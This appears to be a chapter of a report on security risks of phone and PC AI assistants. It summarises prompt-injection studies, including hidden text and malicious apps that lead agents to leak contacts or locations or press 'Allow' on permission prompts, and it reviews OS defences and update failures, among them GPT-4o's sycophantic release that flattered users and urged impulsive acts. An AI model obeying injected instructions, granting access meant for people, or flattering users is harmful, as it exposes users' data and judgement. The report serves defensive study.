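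For each prompt in the test described in RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, the researchers randomly chose an ordinary task, such as correcting spelling, an offensive sentence that Apple's filters should block, and some paragraphs from Wikipedia to stand in for an innocent document. They hid the attack in the document. The attack succeeded if the model produced the offensive sentence instead of doing its task.

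The 76% therefore measures how often the researchers could control what the model wrote. They didn't steal anyone's data in the test. How much harm an attacker could have done depended on the app, and a hijacked model can do little in an app that only summarises web pages. RSAC estimated that 100,000 to one million people, or somewhat more, were using apps that the attack could affect. That range is rough because it is based on the number of App Store reviews and an assumption that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one.

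RSAC told Apple about the attack on 15 October 2025, and Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026. RSAC had seen no sign of criminals using it. Siri AI has newer models, so the figure is a poor guide to how often it would follow an injected instruction. But Siri AI has much more access than most of those apps did.

Antipov (2026) reported on 4 November, in *Apple открыла Siri AI всем разработчикам. Но простым пользователям придётся подождать*, that Apple had opened Siri AI to all developers, so that people will eventually be able to do things by voice that now require opening an app. Apple is holding back some of the more independent functions. According to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026), Ternus wants Siri AI to offer agentic tools, but only once Apple can be sure that users understand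 the risks. Waiting is sensible, but even users who understand prompt injection can't see instructions hidden in white text on a white background.

### Nine phone agents and eleven kinds of attack

In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared commercial phone agents with research prototypes. They tested nine agents against eleven kinds of attack, trying most attacks ten times. Five were prototypes, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other four were commercial products, some from phone makers and some from app developers, and the paper doesn't name them. The attacker was a harmless-looking app that the user had already installed.

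The agents were vulnerable to an average of 6.3 of the eleven attacks. The most vulnerable, a prototype called AppAgent, was susceptible to eight, and the researchers got it to restore a test phone to its factory settings.

The simplest prompt injection test displayed malicious text on the screen. It worked against all five prototypes, succeeding in two to ten out of ten attempts on each. Three of the four commercial agents resisted every attempt. The fourth obeyed the text in eight of ten attempts when it read the screen as an image, but never when it read the app's underlying structure.

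The commercial agents probably did better because they left fewer decisions to the model. Several used it mainly to interpret the request and then followed steps that programmers had written in advance. This is safer, but it limits what an assistant can do. An assistant that chooses each step itself, as Gemini does when it orders a meal in an unfamiliar app, has less of that protection.

All four commercial agents, but none of the prototypes, failed a different test. To save time, the commercial agents opened apps through system shortcuts, including links that lead to a particular page in an app. Wu, Wang and colleagues wrote a malicious app that registered the same links as a popular navigation app. When the agent asked for directions, it sent the start and destination, which could be the user's home and workplace, to the malicious app. The attack worked without any malicious text. The researchers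 reported their findings to the companies, and two phone makers thanked them, but the paper doesn't describe any fixes. The products have probably changed since May 2025.

### Apps that ask the agent for more

In the largest experiment, from November 2026, Wu, Peng and colleagues tested whether a malicious app could use an agent to get data that the phone's sandbox and permissions would normally keep from it (*Who Asked for My Data?*). They tested only research and open-source agents.

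Suppose a user asks the agent to check on a refund in a shopping app. The app displays a page claiming that it must first verify a contact, and it won't show the refund until the agent complies. The researchers tested three ways for the app to get the data:

- The agent opens the address book, reads a phone number and types it into the shopping app.
- The agent uses the phone's share button to send the contact's whole card to the shopping app.
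- The agent presses "Allow" when the phone asks whether the shopping app may read the contacts. The app can then read the entire address book, and may keep that access after the task is over.

Nine agents, five AI models and 83 scenarios on Android, iOS and Huawei's HarmonyOS gave 14,650 runs. The malicious app got the data in 13,835 of them, or 94.4%. The results varied less between the three methods than between the models:

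| Model | Agent retypes the data | Agent shares the data | Agent grants access | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 99.4% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.8% | 99.7% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.2% | 92.6% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 98.7% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80.4% | 83.6% | 81.3% | 81.8% |

The phone's protections worked as designed. The shopping app never broke into the address book, and the system showed a permission prompt when it should have. But the prompt is meant for a person to read and decide on. If the agent can press "Allow", the user's protection depends on the agent's judgement. This is the same confused deputy problem as with the compiler.

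The agents rarely became suspicious, though a person might well do so if a shop asked for their bank balance before discussing a refund. The app failed to get the data in 815 runs. In 357 of these, about 2.4% of all runs, the agent refused, cancelled or denied the request. In the other 458, it ran out of steps or got stuck.

The researchers also tested how much pressure the app needed to apply. They repeated 391 successful cases but made it possible for the agent to finish the task without giving up any data. It still gave up the data in 52% of them. When the app blocked the task without explaining which data it wanted or how to get it, the success rate fell to 1.8%.

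In a test that used a real app, Google Keep, as the source, the agent sent the malicious app a travel note containing dates, a home address and a phone number. Four widely used security scanners found nothing wrong with any of the malicious apps, which contained only ordinary forms, permission requests and sharing functions.

The 94.4% covers only attacks in which the user had the malicious app installed and sent the agent to it. The researchers also designed the app to make the request hard to avoid, so the figure doesn't show how often attacks on phone assistants succeed in general. They didn't test Gemini's or Siri AI's own way of operating apps. For the iPhone tests, they used an iPhone 11, which runs iOS 27 but not Siri AI. The paper reports no fixes by the makers of the agents or the phones.

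### Would a better model solve the problem?

These are among the most recent attack rates for phone agents, but none of the five models was the newest flagship from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The gap between Gemini 3.7 Flash and the others suggests that the attack rate depends on the model, and a stronger model might recognise more attacks.

A more capable agent might also be better at carrying out an attacker's instructions. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) tested six agents on 142 risky tasks in 13 real Android apps and concluded that stronger agents may be more exposed. An agent that can't find the share button, for example, can't share anything with an attacker. The 458 runs that failed because the agent got stuck or ran out of steps fit this explanation, since a more competent agent might have completed some of them. *MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2026) also found that phone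 agents using then state-of-the-art models often failed to prevent harm.

The evidence has a large gap. The tests that gave precise rates for agents that act across apps mostly used prototypes, and the attacks on Gemini showed what was possible but not how often it worked. *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, calls security standards for apps that work with agents "critically underdeveloped".

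### Why a low rate still matters

Suppose an assistant obeys one in every thousand malicious emails it reads. If an attacker sends ten million, and a tenth of the recipients ask the assistant about their inbox while the email is there, the assistant reads a million malicious emails and obeys a thousand. These numbers are invented, but Nassi and colleagues note that attacking more people takes hardly any extra effort, because the attacker only has to send the same invitation again.

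A low success rate is also more dangerous for a person who is targeted repeatedly. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% success rate, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 63%.

Real attempts to take control of an assistant aren't independent. A hundred copies of the same message might all fail for the same reason. An attacker can also buy the same phone their targets use, try thousands of wordings in private and send only the one that worked. Since many people have the same assistant, that message has a good chance of working on their phones too. The success rate of the message an attacker sends can therefore be much higher than the average over many test messages.

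A spam filter that catches 99.9% of junk mail is excellent, because each message it misses wastes only a few seconds. Catching 99.9% of malicious instructions is less reassuring for an assistant that can open the windows in someone's home, because a single missed instruction could let an attacker open them.

Criminals have started trying to take control of AI assistants through email. Mascellino (October 2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant. This doesn't prove that any assistant obeyed the emails, but someone already sending a million of them can add a few lines for the assistant with almost no extra effort.

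## How can the operating system limit what the assistant does?

An operating system can limit the damage from a malicious instruction even if the assistant's model follows it. To email a bank statement to a stranger, for example, the model needs the operating system's help to reach the file and the email app, and the system can refuse. There are four main kinds of limit, and the bakery newsletter, whose hidden text made an assistant set a daily reminder to buy rye bread, illustrates what each one does.

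- Separate identity: the assistant acts under its own name, so the system can tell its actions from the customer's and apply stricter rules to them.
- Narrow access: the assistant can reach only what the task needs. If it can read email but can't set reminders, the hidden text achieves nothing.
- Confirmation: the system asks the customer before it sets the reminder.
- Data-flow tracking: the system remembers that "rye bread" came from a stranger's email and applies rules to whatever the assistant does with it. It can also follow a bank statement through the assistant's work and stop it from leaving the phone.

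For decades, operating systems have assigned identities and permissions to each program as a whole. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that five agents widely used on software developers' computers now do much of an operating system's work, such as managing files and network connections, but contain almost none of its protections. A sandbox around such an agent limits what it can reach, but doesn't separate a stranger's email from the user's private data once the agent has read both.

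### Windows gives each agent its own account

Microsoft's agent workspace limits an agent mostly by giving it a separate account and narrow access. The agent works in its own desktop while the user carries on working in theirs. The workspace is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. Windows doesn't create the agent accounts until then, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025).

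Windows runs the agent in a separate session, as it would for another person, so it may warn a user who shuts down the PC that someone else is still using it. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists this as a known issue. A full virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside the real one, would usually be harder to break out of, but the same page says Microsoft chose a session because it is more efficient for common tasks.

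An agent can ask for access to six personal folders. It can also open any folder that every account on the PC can open, and use any app installed for all users. The owner can restrict apps by installing them only for particular people or agents.

Microsoft warns on the page that malicious content in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead it to steal data or install malware. It recommends that people understand this before turning the setting on. The workspace reduces this risk. For instance, a hijacked agent can't normally open the folder where a browser keeps its saved passwords, because that folder isn't one of the six. But if the user has let the agent into Documents, it can read a tax return there, and the folder rules don't restrict where it sends what it reads.

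#### What has changed since November 2025

The workspace was in private preview when Microsoft (2025) presented it in November. *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (Windows Latest, 2025) pointed out that Microsoft's documentation at the time implied that turning on the setting automatically gave agents access to all six folders. Microsoft updated the documentation after Windows Latest asked about it.

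In test versions from December 2025, Windows asks for consent when an agent requests the folders. The user can set each agent to "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow". Windows also asks before an agent uses a connector, which is software that links agents to an app or system tool. By default, Windows runs connectors inside the workspace.

Asking for permission separately for each agent is a clear improvement, but each choice covers all six folders at once. Someone who wants an agent to sort their holiday photos has to give it access to their documents too. As of June 2026, Microsoft still described the setting as a preview and promised finer controls before general release.

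### Android's two routes

On Android, the limits depend on whether the assistant uses a structured app action or screen automation.

A structured action has a name and a fixed set of values. In an example from Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, a user wants a reminder to pick up a package at work at 5 pm, so the assistant calls the task app's "create task" function and fills in a title, a time and a location. Only system assistants that Android has authorised may call another app's functions. In May 2026, Google was testing the connection to Gemini privately with selected partners. By the end of November, developers could apply for a preview programme to publish their functions with Gemini.

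Every call passes through one part of Android. In the source code that utzcoz analysed in March 2026, Android first verifies the calling app's identity. It then checks that the employer's policy, if there is one, allows the call, that the assistant has access to the target app, and that the function is switched on.

Google reserves screen automation for preinstalled assistants. The assistant requests a session with up to six named apps, and the system prompts the user for permission. The apps then run in a virtual window, with only one session active at a time. The user can take over at any point. In the March source code, Android also wouldn't start a session on a locked phone, so someone ordering dinner with the phone in their pocket would first have to unlock it.

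utzcoz found another restriction that matters for the attacks on research agents, in which a malicious app got the agent to press "Allow" on a permission prompt. Android keeps the component that displays those prompts out of the virtual window, so the assistant shouldn't be able to press the button there. In a stricter mode, it also keeps out every app not named for the session. A malicious shopping app could then get a phone number from the address book only if the address book was one of the named apps, or if the assistant already knew the number.

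| | Structured app action | Screen automation |
|---|---|---|
| What the app's developer has to do | Declare the action | Nothing |
| What the assistant receives | The result of the call | Pictures of whatever the app displays |
| What the system can check | The action and its values | Which app is open, and where the assistant taps or what it types |
| What the user can watch | Usually nothing | The virtual window, live |

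Structured actions are easier for software to check because the call specifies what it will do before it runs. If the assistant wants to send a message, a rule can compare the recipient with the user's contacts. With screen automation, the system receives a tap at a point on the display, which might put milk in the cart or pay for it, depending on what the app is showing. A structured action also reports whether it worked, while an assistant reading the screen has to infer this from a picture and can get it wrong.

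Screen automation is easier for a person to follow than a structured action, which happens in the background. Google lets users watch Gemini operate an app, and if they look away, a notification that they can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen.

According to Google's help page for screen automation, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini takes the structured route through a connected app when it can. That is probably safer as well as faster. But it doesn't solve the confused deputy problem. The bakery's reminder would still pass every check that utzcoz describes, because an authorised assistant would be calling an enabled function with valid values.

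### GAAP: fixed rules about where data may go

To catch that kind of problem, a system has to keep track of where information came from. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a research system that does this for private data. GAAP applies fixed rules instead of relying on a second AI model to judge whether an action looks safe, so a cleverly worded email can't override them.

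Suppose a user asks an assistant to check them in for a flight, and the airline needs their date of birth.

1. The model writes a plan in a simple programming language: look up "date of birth", then send it to the airline. The model sees the name of the item but not the date.
2. GAAP runs the plan. It fetches the date from its own storage and attaches a label to it. Anything the plan derives from the date gets the same label.
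3. Before it contacts the airline, GAAP looks up whether the user has allowed this airline to have their date of birth.
4. If the user has never answered that question, GAAP asks them and saves the answer.
5. GAAP records that the airline now has the date. If the user later wants to email the airline's confirmation to a friend, GAAP assumes that the confirmation may contain the date of birth and checks whether the friend may have it.

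A malicious instruction can change the plan, but it can't remove the labels or alter the user's saved answers. The researchers tested seven attacks on 20 tasks, and none got private data past GAAP. All seven worked on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five worked at least sometimes when a second model judged each action, and five worked against Conseca, an earlier system in which an isolated model writes the rules.

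Twenty tasks is a small test, but GAAP's design itself rules out unauthorised disclosure as long as its code is correct and someone has accurately described what each outside service does with data. An email service, for example, passes a message to the recipient as well as to the email company. The researchers expect volunteers to write and check these descriptions, and a mistake in one could allow data to be disclosed without authorisation.

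Across two standard sets of tasks, GAAP's protection raised the cost of running the model from $28.25 to $80.78 and the average time per task from 28 to 188 seconds. GAAP completed about as many tasks as the unprotected agent on the easier set, but did about 10% worse on the harder one, where the agent often has to react to surprises. One purchase failed because the plan ruled out pressing the checkout button twice. The shop asked for a one-time code and a second attempt, but the agent followed the plan and did not press the button again.

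GAAP protects only confidentiality. It wouldn't stop a hijacked assistant from deleting a calendar event or setting the rye bread reminder, because neither action sends private data anywhere new. It also doesn't protect anything users type into the request. It needs calls with clearly defined values, so it would fit Android's structured actions much better than an assistant that works by looking at screenshots and tapping.

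### Aura: dividing the assistant into parts

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, found that one component of the Doubao phone assistant could capture protected screens and send taps to any app. An attacker who took over the assistant would therefore effectively control the whole phone.

Their alternative, Aura, splits the work between a system agent and a separate agent for each app. The system agent interprets the request and makes a plan, but it can't operate other companies' apps. Each app's agent runs in a sandbox and receives only the details it needs. A protected part of the operating system checks every message between the system agent and the app agents. An agent that books train tickets has no access to notifications, so it can't leak a private message that arrives during the booking. Each app's agent also has a signed list of the internet addresses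 it may contact, which limits where it could send data if it were hijacked.

Aura also tracks data flow, but to protect actions as well as secrets. It marks everything from a web page or another app as untrusted. The assistant needs the user's approval before it can use this material in a payment or another sensitive step.

The team gave Aura and two versions of Doubao 45 tasks that an assistant should refuse or handle with care. Aura carried out 2 of the harmful requests (4.4%), while the Doubao versions carried out 19 and 18 (42.2% and 40.0%). Aura also completed 33 of 35 ordinary tasks, compared with 26 and 27 for the Doubao versions. It took about 69 seconds per task, while Doubao took more than seven minutes.

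These figures probably overstate how well Aura would work on a real phone. It ran on a simulated device with mock versions of the apps' interfaces, while Doubao had to navigate actual screens. The result is also weak evidence about prompt injection, because both Doubao versions already resisted all ten injection tasks. Aura's advantage came from the other 35 tasks. In one case, a user asked for a memo to be forwarded, but the memo contained a passcode and an instruction not to share it. Doubao sent the passcode, and Aura stopped the message.

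Aura caught this by having a language model compare the message with the memo, so this part of its protection can make errors of interpretation that GAAP's rules can't. Aura failed two ordinary tasks, one of them because the checking model blocked something harmless. But GAAP has no rule that could be applied to the meaning of a sentence in a memo. A finished product would probably need fixed rules for what must never happen and a model for what depends on meaning.

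A third design could hide secrets even from an assistant that works through the screen. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) modifies Android so that the agent sees a placeholder instead of a card number or home address. If the user agrees to a payment, a trusted part of the system fills in the real number without showing it to the agent. This works only if the system recognises the card number as sensitive, either because the app's developer marked it or through detection rules, which can miss things, as Recall's filter has.

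### Do tight limits make the assistant less useful?

Restrictions often make an assistant less useful. GAAP failed some tasks on the harder set, and an earlier system called CaMeL, which fixes the whole plan before the agent sees any results, completed none of them. Doubao's makers reduced its risk partly by keeping it out of banking and messaging apps, where many people would want help. If a restricted assistant fails too often, users have a reason to loosen the restrictions or switch to a competitor with fewer.

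Aura and AOHP seem to show the opposite, since both were more useful than the systems they were compared with. In AOHP's test of 30 tasks, the same agent completed 76% on AOHP and 54% on ordinary Android. On the tasks it completed on both systems, it processed about half as much text with AOHP. But AOHP also gave the agent better ways to use apps, such as a structured description of the screen. Those improvements, rather than the limits, probably explain most of the gain.

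A platform owner can make an assistant both safer and more capable if apps offer it clear, structured actions. That depends on the app makers, and the makers of China's largest apps have mostly refused to give Doubao access. Where app makers don't cooperate, the only options are screen automation or no access.

### People approve prompts by habit

All of these designs prompt the user when the rules don't settle a question. Research on older kinds of prompts suggests that many people won't read the new ones.

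Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied Android in 2012, when Android still showed users a list of an app's permissions before installation. Only 17% of participants in their laboratory study paid attention to the list. In an online survey of 308 people, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

People do care about the decisions, though. In 2015, Primal Wijesekera and colleagues recorded what apps accessed on 36 people's phones for a week and then showed the participants examples. The participants wanted to block more than a third of the requests, and their answers depended on the situation, such as whether they were using the app at the time. With the old list, they had to decide once, before they could know the circumstances of each request.

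People also heed some warnings more than others. Devdatta Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about insecure connections, but less than a quarter of those about malware or phishing. Connection warnings were often false alarms. People probably learn which prompts are worth reading, so an assistant that constantly asks about harmless things is likely to teach them to say yes.

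GAAP, one of the few systems with published numbers on how often it questions the user, asked an average of 1.5 questions per task. Conseca asked 0.2, but it left more decisions to a model and let some attacks through. Saving the user's answers cut the number of questions GAAP asked in one early task from 57 to 7. At 1.5 questions per task, someone who gave such an assistant ten tasks a day would answer about 5,500 questions a year, though the number should fall as they repeat similar tasks.

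Stanley and colleagues used prepared answers to these questions where they could and handled the rest by hand, rather than having ordinary users answer them. The perfect score against attacks therefore depends on the assumption that users answer sensibly. GAAP guarantees only that data goes where the user has allowed it, so it gives little protection to a user who allows everything.

#### Asking less, and asking better

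Without a description of the email service, GAAP would have to request permission to share all the user's files with everyone the service can reach. With one, it requests permission to send the file feedback.txt to a particular address, which most people could decide on sensibly even in a hurry.

It also matters whether the assistant or the operating system writes the confirmation question. In SafeBreach's attack on Gemini, the victim heard a harmless question and approved a hidden request. If the operating system writes the question using the actual recipient and text, a hijacked model can't describe the action as something else. Structured actions make this easy because they already contain those values.

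Users can carry out the riskiest steps themselves instead of just approving them. According to Google's help page, Gemini may ask the user to "take control" to enter a password, sign in or finalise a transaction. Finding and pressing the payment button takes more attention than answering yes. But this protection depends partly on Gemini recognising when to hand over control, and Google warns on the same page that a malicious instruction could trick the assistant into placing an order without the user's confirmation. Confirmation is more secure when the operating system enforces it, because the model can't skip it.

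The operating system shows the prompt for starting screen automation. 9to5Google found that the prompt was set to "Ask every time" in an early 2026 test version. Users who get tired of being asked can choose "Always allow", and those who use the assistant most have the strongest reason to do so.

### Who reads the log?

Google calls monitoring the most important way for users to protect themselves during screen automation. It also holds them responsible for what Gemini does, including mistakes and unexpected purchases. Yet Gemini keeps working after the user closes the chat, and few people will want an assistant to order their groceries if they have to watch it. Many will find out what it did only afterwards, if at all.

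A log can help users check what the assistant has done. Android records each structured action for seven days, according to utzcoz. Each entry lists the assistant, the app, the time and how long the action took, and it can link back to the conversation that led to the action. The fields utzcoz lists don't include the values passed to the app, so an entry might show that Gemini used the messaging app at 2:14 pm, but not whom it wrote to.

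Google planned to give ordinary users an even shorter history, of 24 hours, in Android's privacy dashboard. Android Authority (2026) reported on 31 August that a test version of Android 17 had a dashboard for AI agents, apparently including those from other companies. Someone who learns on Monday that their phone sent a strange message on Friday would find no record of it in a 24-hour history.

The log also has to be out of the assistant's reach, or a hijacked assistant could delete the record of what it did. Microsoft's principles for Windows agents say that Windows should be able to keep a "tamper-evident audit log", which reveals later changes. Microsoft already attributes everything an agent does in the workspace to the agent's own account. That could matter in a dispute over a purchase, because the record would show whether the person or the agent had clicked. Aura lets the user export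 a signed summary that an outsider can check.

Employers may have security staff who review these logs, but most households don't. Software could do some of the review, for example by alerting the owner when the assistant first messages an unknown number at three in the morning. But to show what the assistant disclosed, the log would need to contain the message itself, and anyone who got into the log could then read it, much as they could in Recall.

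## What changes when one update reaches every device?

An assistant can change a lot after its owner has learned how it behaves. New abilities and settings arrive with the yearly release of the operating system, and fixes and smaller features follow about once a month. The company can also replace a model on its servers at any time, often without showing users a new version number.

| Schedule | Apple | Android | Windows |
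|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly system release | New assistant and settings, such as Siri AI in iOS 27 | New data for assistants, such as device information in Android 17 | Version 26H2, which mostly turned on features already delivered |
| Patches and smaller releases | Security fixes and new controls, such as Excluded Apps in iOS 27.2 | Security patches and, on Pixel phones, new Gemini features | Security fixes, new features and on-device models |
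| Any day, from the company's servers | Models on Private Cloud Compute | Gemini's cloud models and the list of apps Gemini can operate | Copilot's cloud models |

The yearly Windows release adds little. Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (29 September 2026) describes a small package that turns on selected features, because monthly updates had already put many of them on people's PCs. Someone who puts off the yearly release to avoid new features may already have them.

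Windows also gets new on-device models through its regular updates. Microsoft updated Phi Silica, a small language model that summarises and rewrites text on newer PCs, on 13 dates between 25 April 2025 and 30 April 2026, according to a table it published. Some of these updates went only to PCs with a particular make of processor. In its notes for the May 2026 version, Microsoft says that the update installs automatically and "includes improvements", but doesn't describe them. Windows Latest had already complained in January, in *Windows 11 AI Component updates* (2026), that Microsoft gave no detailed account of such changes.

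Replacing a cloud model requires even less of the user. Windows Latest (2025) reported that users didn't have to update the app when Microsoft brought OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to Copilot in November 2025. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 became the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.6 is now the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Both changes were public, but a user who missed the news could easily have noticed only that the answers were a bit different.

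Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a partial exception, since outsiders can see when Apple publishes new server software, but they can't tell from the software's fingerprint how the assistant's answers will change.

### Why a new model is harder to test than new code

Suppose a programmer changes a few lines of code to fix a bug that made the calendar show the wrong day. A colleague can read those lines, work out which parts of the calendar depend on them and write a test with one correct answer. Mistakes still get through, but the programmers know roughly where to look for them.

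Retraining a language model makes small changes to millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do differently. Every request passes through the model, so an update meant to improve email summaries might also affect how the assistant words a text to the user's boss, or whether it asks before deleting a photo. Testers can try only a small sample of the possible cases, because people can phrase a request in countless ways and the assistant's answer also depends on their messages and what is on the screen. Many requests also have no single correct answer to test against.

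Microsoft therefore cannot publish a complete list of what changed in Phi Silica, but it could publish test results from before and after the update, which would give users more information than the word "improvements" does.

Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Declarative Agents Get GPT-5.2 Boost with Better Reasoning* advises organisations to retest their most important tasks when the model changes, check accuracy and tone, and rewrite prompts if necessary. A large employer might do this, but few households will. Security researchers also have to repeat their tests, because a hidden instruction that the old model ignored may work on the new one.

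An update can raise an assistant's average score while making it worse at one kind of request. If it improves three answers in a hundred and spoils one, the average goes up, even though the spoiled answers may all be about one subject, such as medicines.

### OpenAI's flattering update

The best-documented failure of this kind happened in ChatGPT, an app and website that about 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

 

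On Thursday, 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and by Friday all users had it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about another 24 hours.

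OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. For this update, it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

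The checks before release didn't stop the update. OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

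The trial with users was a poor safeguard against this fault because flattery makes people like a model more. OpenAI also expected the change to be subtle and so hadn't announced the update, which left users with no particular reason to be suspicious when ChatGPT praised their ideas.

ChatGPT could urge someone to send an angry message to a relative. A system-level assistant with the same fault might offer to send it.

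### One fault in 100,000 sessions

Some faults are too rare to show up in tests at all. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose an update makes an assistant send a message to the wrong person in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, and the company runs 10,000 test sessions before release. The chance that the fault never appears in those tests is about 90% (0.99999^10,000). For a 95% chance of the fault appearing at least once, the company would need about 300,000 sessions, and a tester would still have to notice that the recipient was wrong.

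After the release, each person uses the assistant once a day. The fault occurs about 100 times a day on 10 million devices and about 10,000 times a day on a billion, although the assistant is as reliable for each user as it was in the tests.

A company can prevent most of these errors with a staged rollout, releasing the update to a small share of devices first and to more if nothing goes wrong. If it starts with 1% of the billion devices and stops after three days, about 300 messages go to the wrong person, compared with 30,000 over the same three days if it had updated every device at once.

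That comparison assumes the company notices the problem equally fast in both cases, but it gets fewer complaints when fewer users have the update. Suppose one in 50 affected users reports the error, and staff recognise a pattern after 20 reports. They would notice the problem after about 1,000 errors, which takes ten days at 1% of devices and less than two and a half hours at 100%. If withdrawing the update takes another day, the total is about 1,100 errors with the staged rollout and 11,000 without it.

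The company avoids those 10,000 errors only if it waits long enough before sending the update to everyone. After a week at 1%, it would have just 14 reports, and if it then expanded to all devices, total errors would still reach about 11,000.

Companies differ a lot in how long they take to release an update to everyone. Windows 11 26H2 took about four weeks to reach all eligible PCs (Huculak, *Microsoft makes Windows 11 26H2 available to more PCs*, 27 October 2026). OpenAI took about a day to go from its small trial to all GPT-4o users.

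Who gets new features first also matters. According to Microsoft's description of the Windows release cycle, the company gradually turns on new features on PCs that no organisation manages, but on managed PCs it leaves some of the more disruptive ones off until the next yearly release. Households therefore test some features for employers, probably without knowing it.

### What a staged rollout misses

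A staged rollout works best for catching faults that appear early, in the first group, and are easy to recognize. GPT-4o's flattery was hard to recognize as a fault because it looked like success. A security hole may cause no trouble until somebody exploits it, and an attacker has good reason to wait until everyone has the update. The first group can also differ from the users who get the update later. Apple started Siri AI in English, for instance, and months of English requests may reveal little about mistakes in Japanese.

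Other faults appear only under unusual conditions. In July 2026, Microsoft updated the servers that direct traffic for Microsoft 365, its email and office services. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update passed its load tests and then ran worldwide for more than three months without problems. But the tests had focused on weaker machines, and the defect was worse on newer ones with more processor cores.

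On 12 November, maintenance had left fewer servers available, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto them, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft (2026) considers this combination normal, but together with the defect it made servers stop responding. Their traffic moved to other servers, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% of servers were unresponsive.

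The Microsoft 365 outage lasted almost 24 hours and also affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft couldn't quickly undo the change with its normal methods because the faulty code was several months old. The defect was in ordinary server software, so this kind of failure can happen without an AI model. But a cloud assistant depends on such servers too, and a staged rollout of a new model wouldn't show how they behave under the worst conditions.

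### The same flaw on every device

If a thousand secretaries receive the same fraudulent email, a few may fall for it. They have different experience and habits, so their mistakes are largely independent. A thousand phones running the same AI model are much more likely to make the same mistake.

Suppose a thousand people have completely different assistants, and each assistant has a 1% chance of obeying a malicious email. About ten of them will obey any given email. Now suppose everyone has the same assistant, and 1% of malicious emails work on it every time. The average is still ten per email, but 99 out of 100 emails do nothing and one works on all thousand phones. An attacker who can test emails on their own phone will send only the ones that work.

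Real assistants fall between these extremes. The same model can give different answers to the same request, and it receives different messages on each phone. Apple uses two sizes of on-device model, and Microsoft's versions vary by processor. But Apple bases its current models on Google's Gemini, so iPhones and Android phones could share some weaknesses, though no one seems to have shown that they do.

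The worry is older than AI assistants. In 2003, the security researcher Dan Geer and several colleagues warned that because most of the world's computers ran Windows, a single attack could spread to most of them. The usual reply is that variety creates more work, because someone has to find and fix the flaws in every system.

#### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a single faulty file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. It came from CrowdStrike, a company whose security software runs deep inside Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

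The file contained data that helped the software recognise new attacks. It made the software look for a 21st value where there were only 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed couldn't start up to download the correction, so someone had to repair them by hand.

CrowdStrike had released new versions of its program in stages, and customers could stay a version behind. But it sent data files like this one to everyone at once, because they were supposed to be routine and urgent. A platform owner could make the same mistake with an assistant. A change to the model's standing instructions, or to the list of apps it can operate, doesn't look like a new version of the software, but it can change what the assistant does on every device.

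A bad assistant update could be harder to notice than a crash, because the phone would probably keep working and most users might never see anything wrong. CrowdStrike discovered its error within about an hour, whereas OpenAI needed until Sunday to conclude that its model was too flattering. If the fault is in a cloud model, repair is much easier than it was for CrowdStrike, because the company can restore the old model without touching any phones. But a faulty assistant, unlike a crashed computer, may go on sending messages and buying things, and restoring the old model doesn't undo those actions.

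An update to an assistant could also affect more devices. Microsoft estimated that less than 1% of Windows computers crashed, whereas a system-level assistant could eventually run on most of a platform's devices.

### Central updates also deliver fixes

The same update system that spreads a fault to a billion devices can deliver a fix just as fast. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery within hours by changing its instructions, and no user had to install anything. If a thousand small companies each supplied their own assistant, some would block a newly discovered attack within days and others never would.

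Fixes for on-device models tend to take longer. RSAC reported its attack on Apple's on-device model to Apple, which released stronger protections in a system update more than five months later. Apple presumably spent some of that time developing them. The protections reached only people who installed the update.

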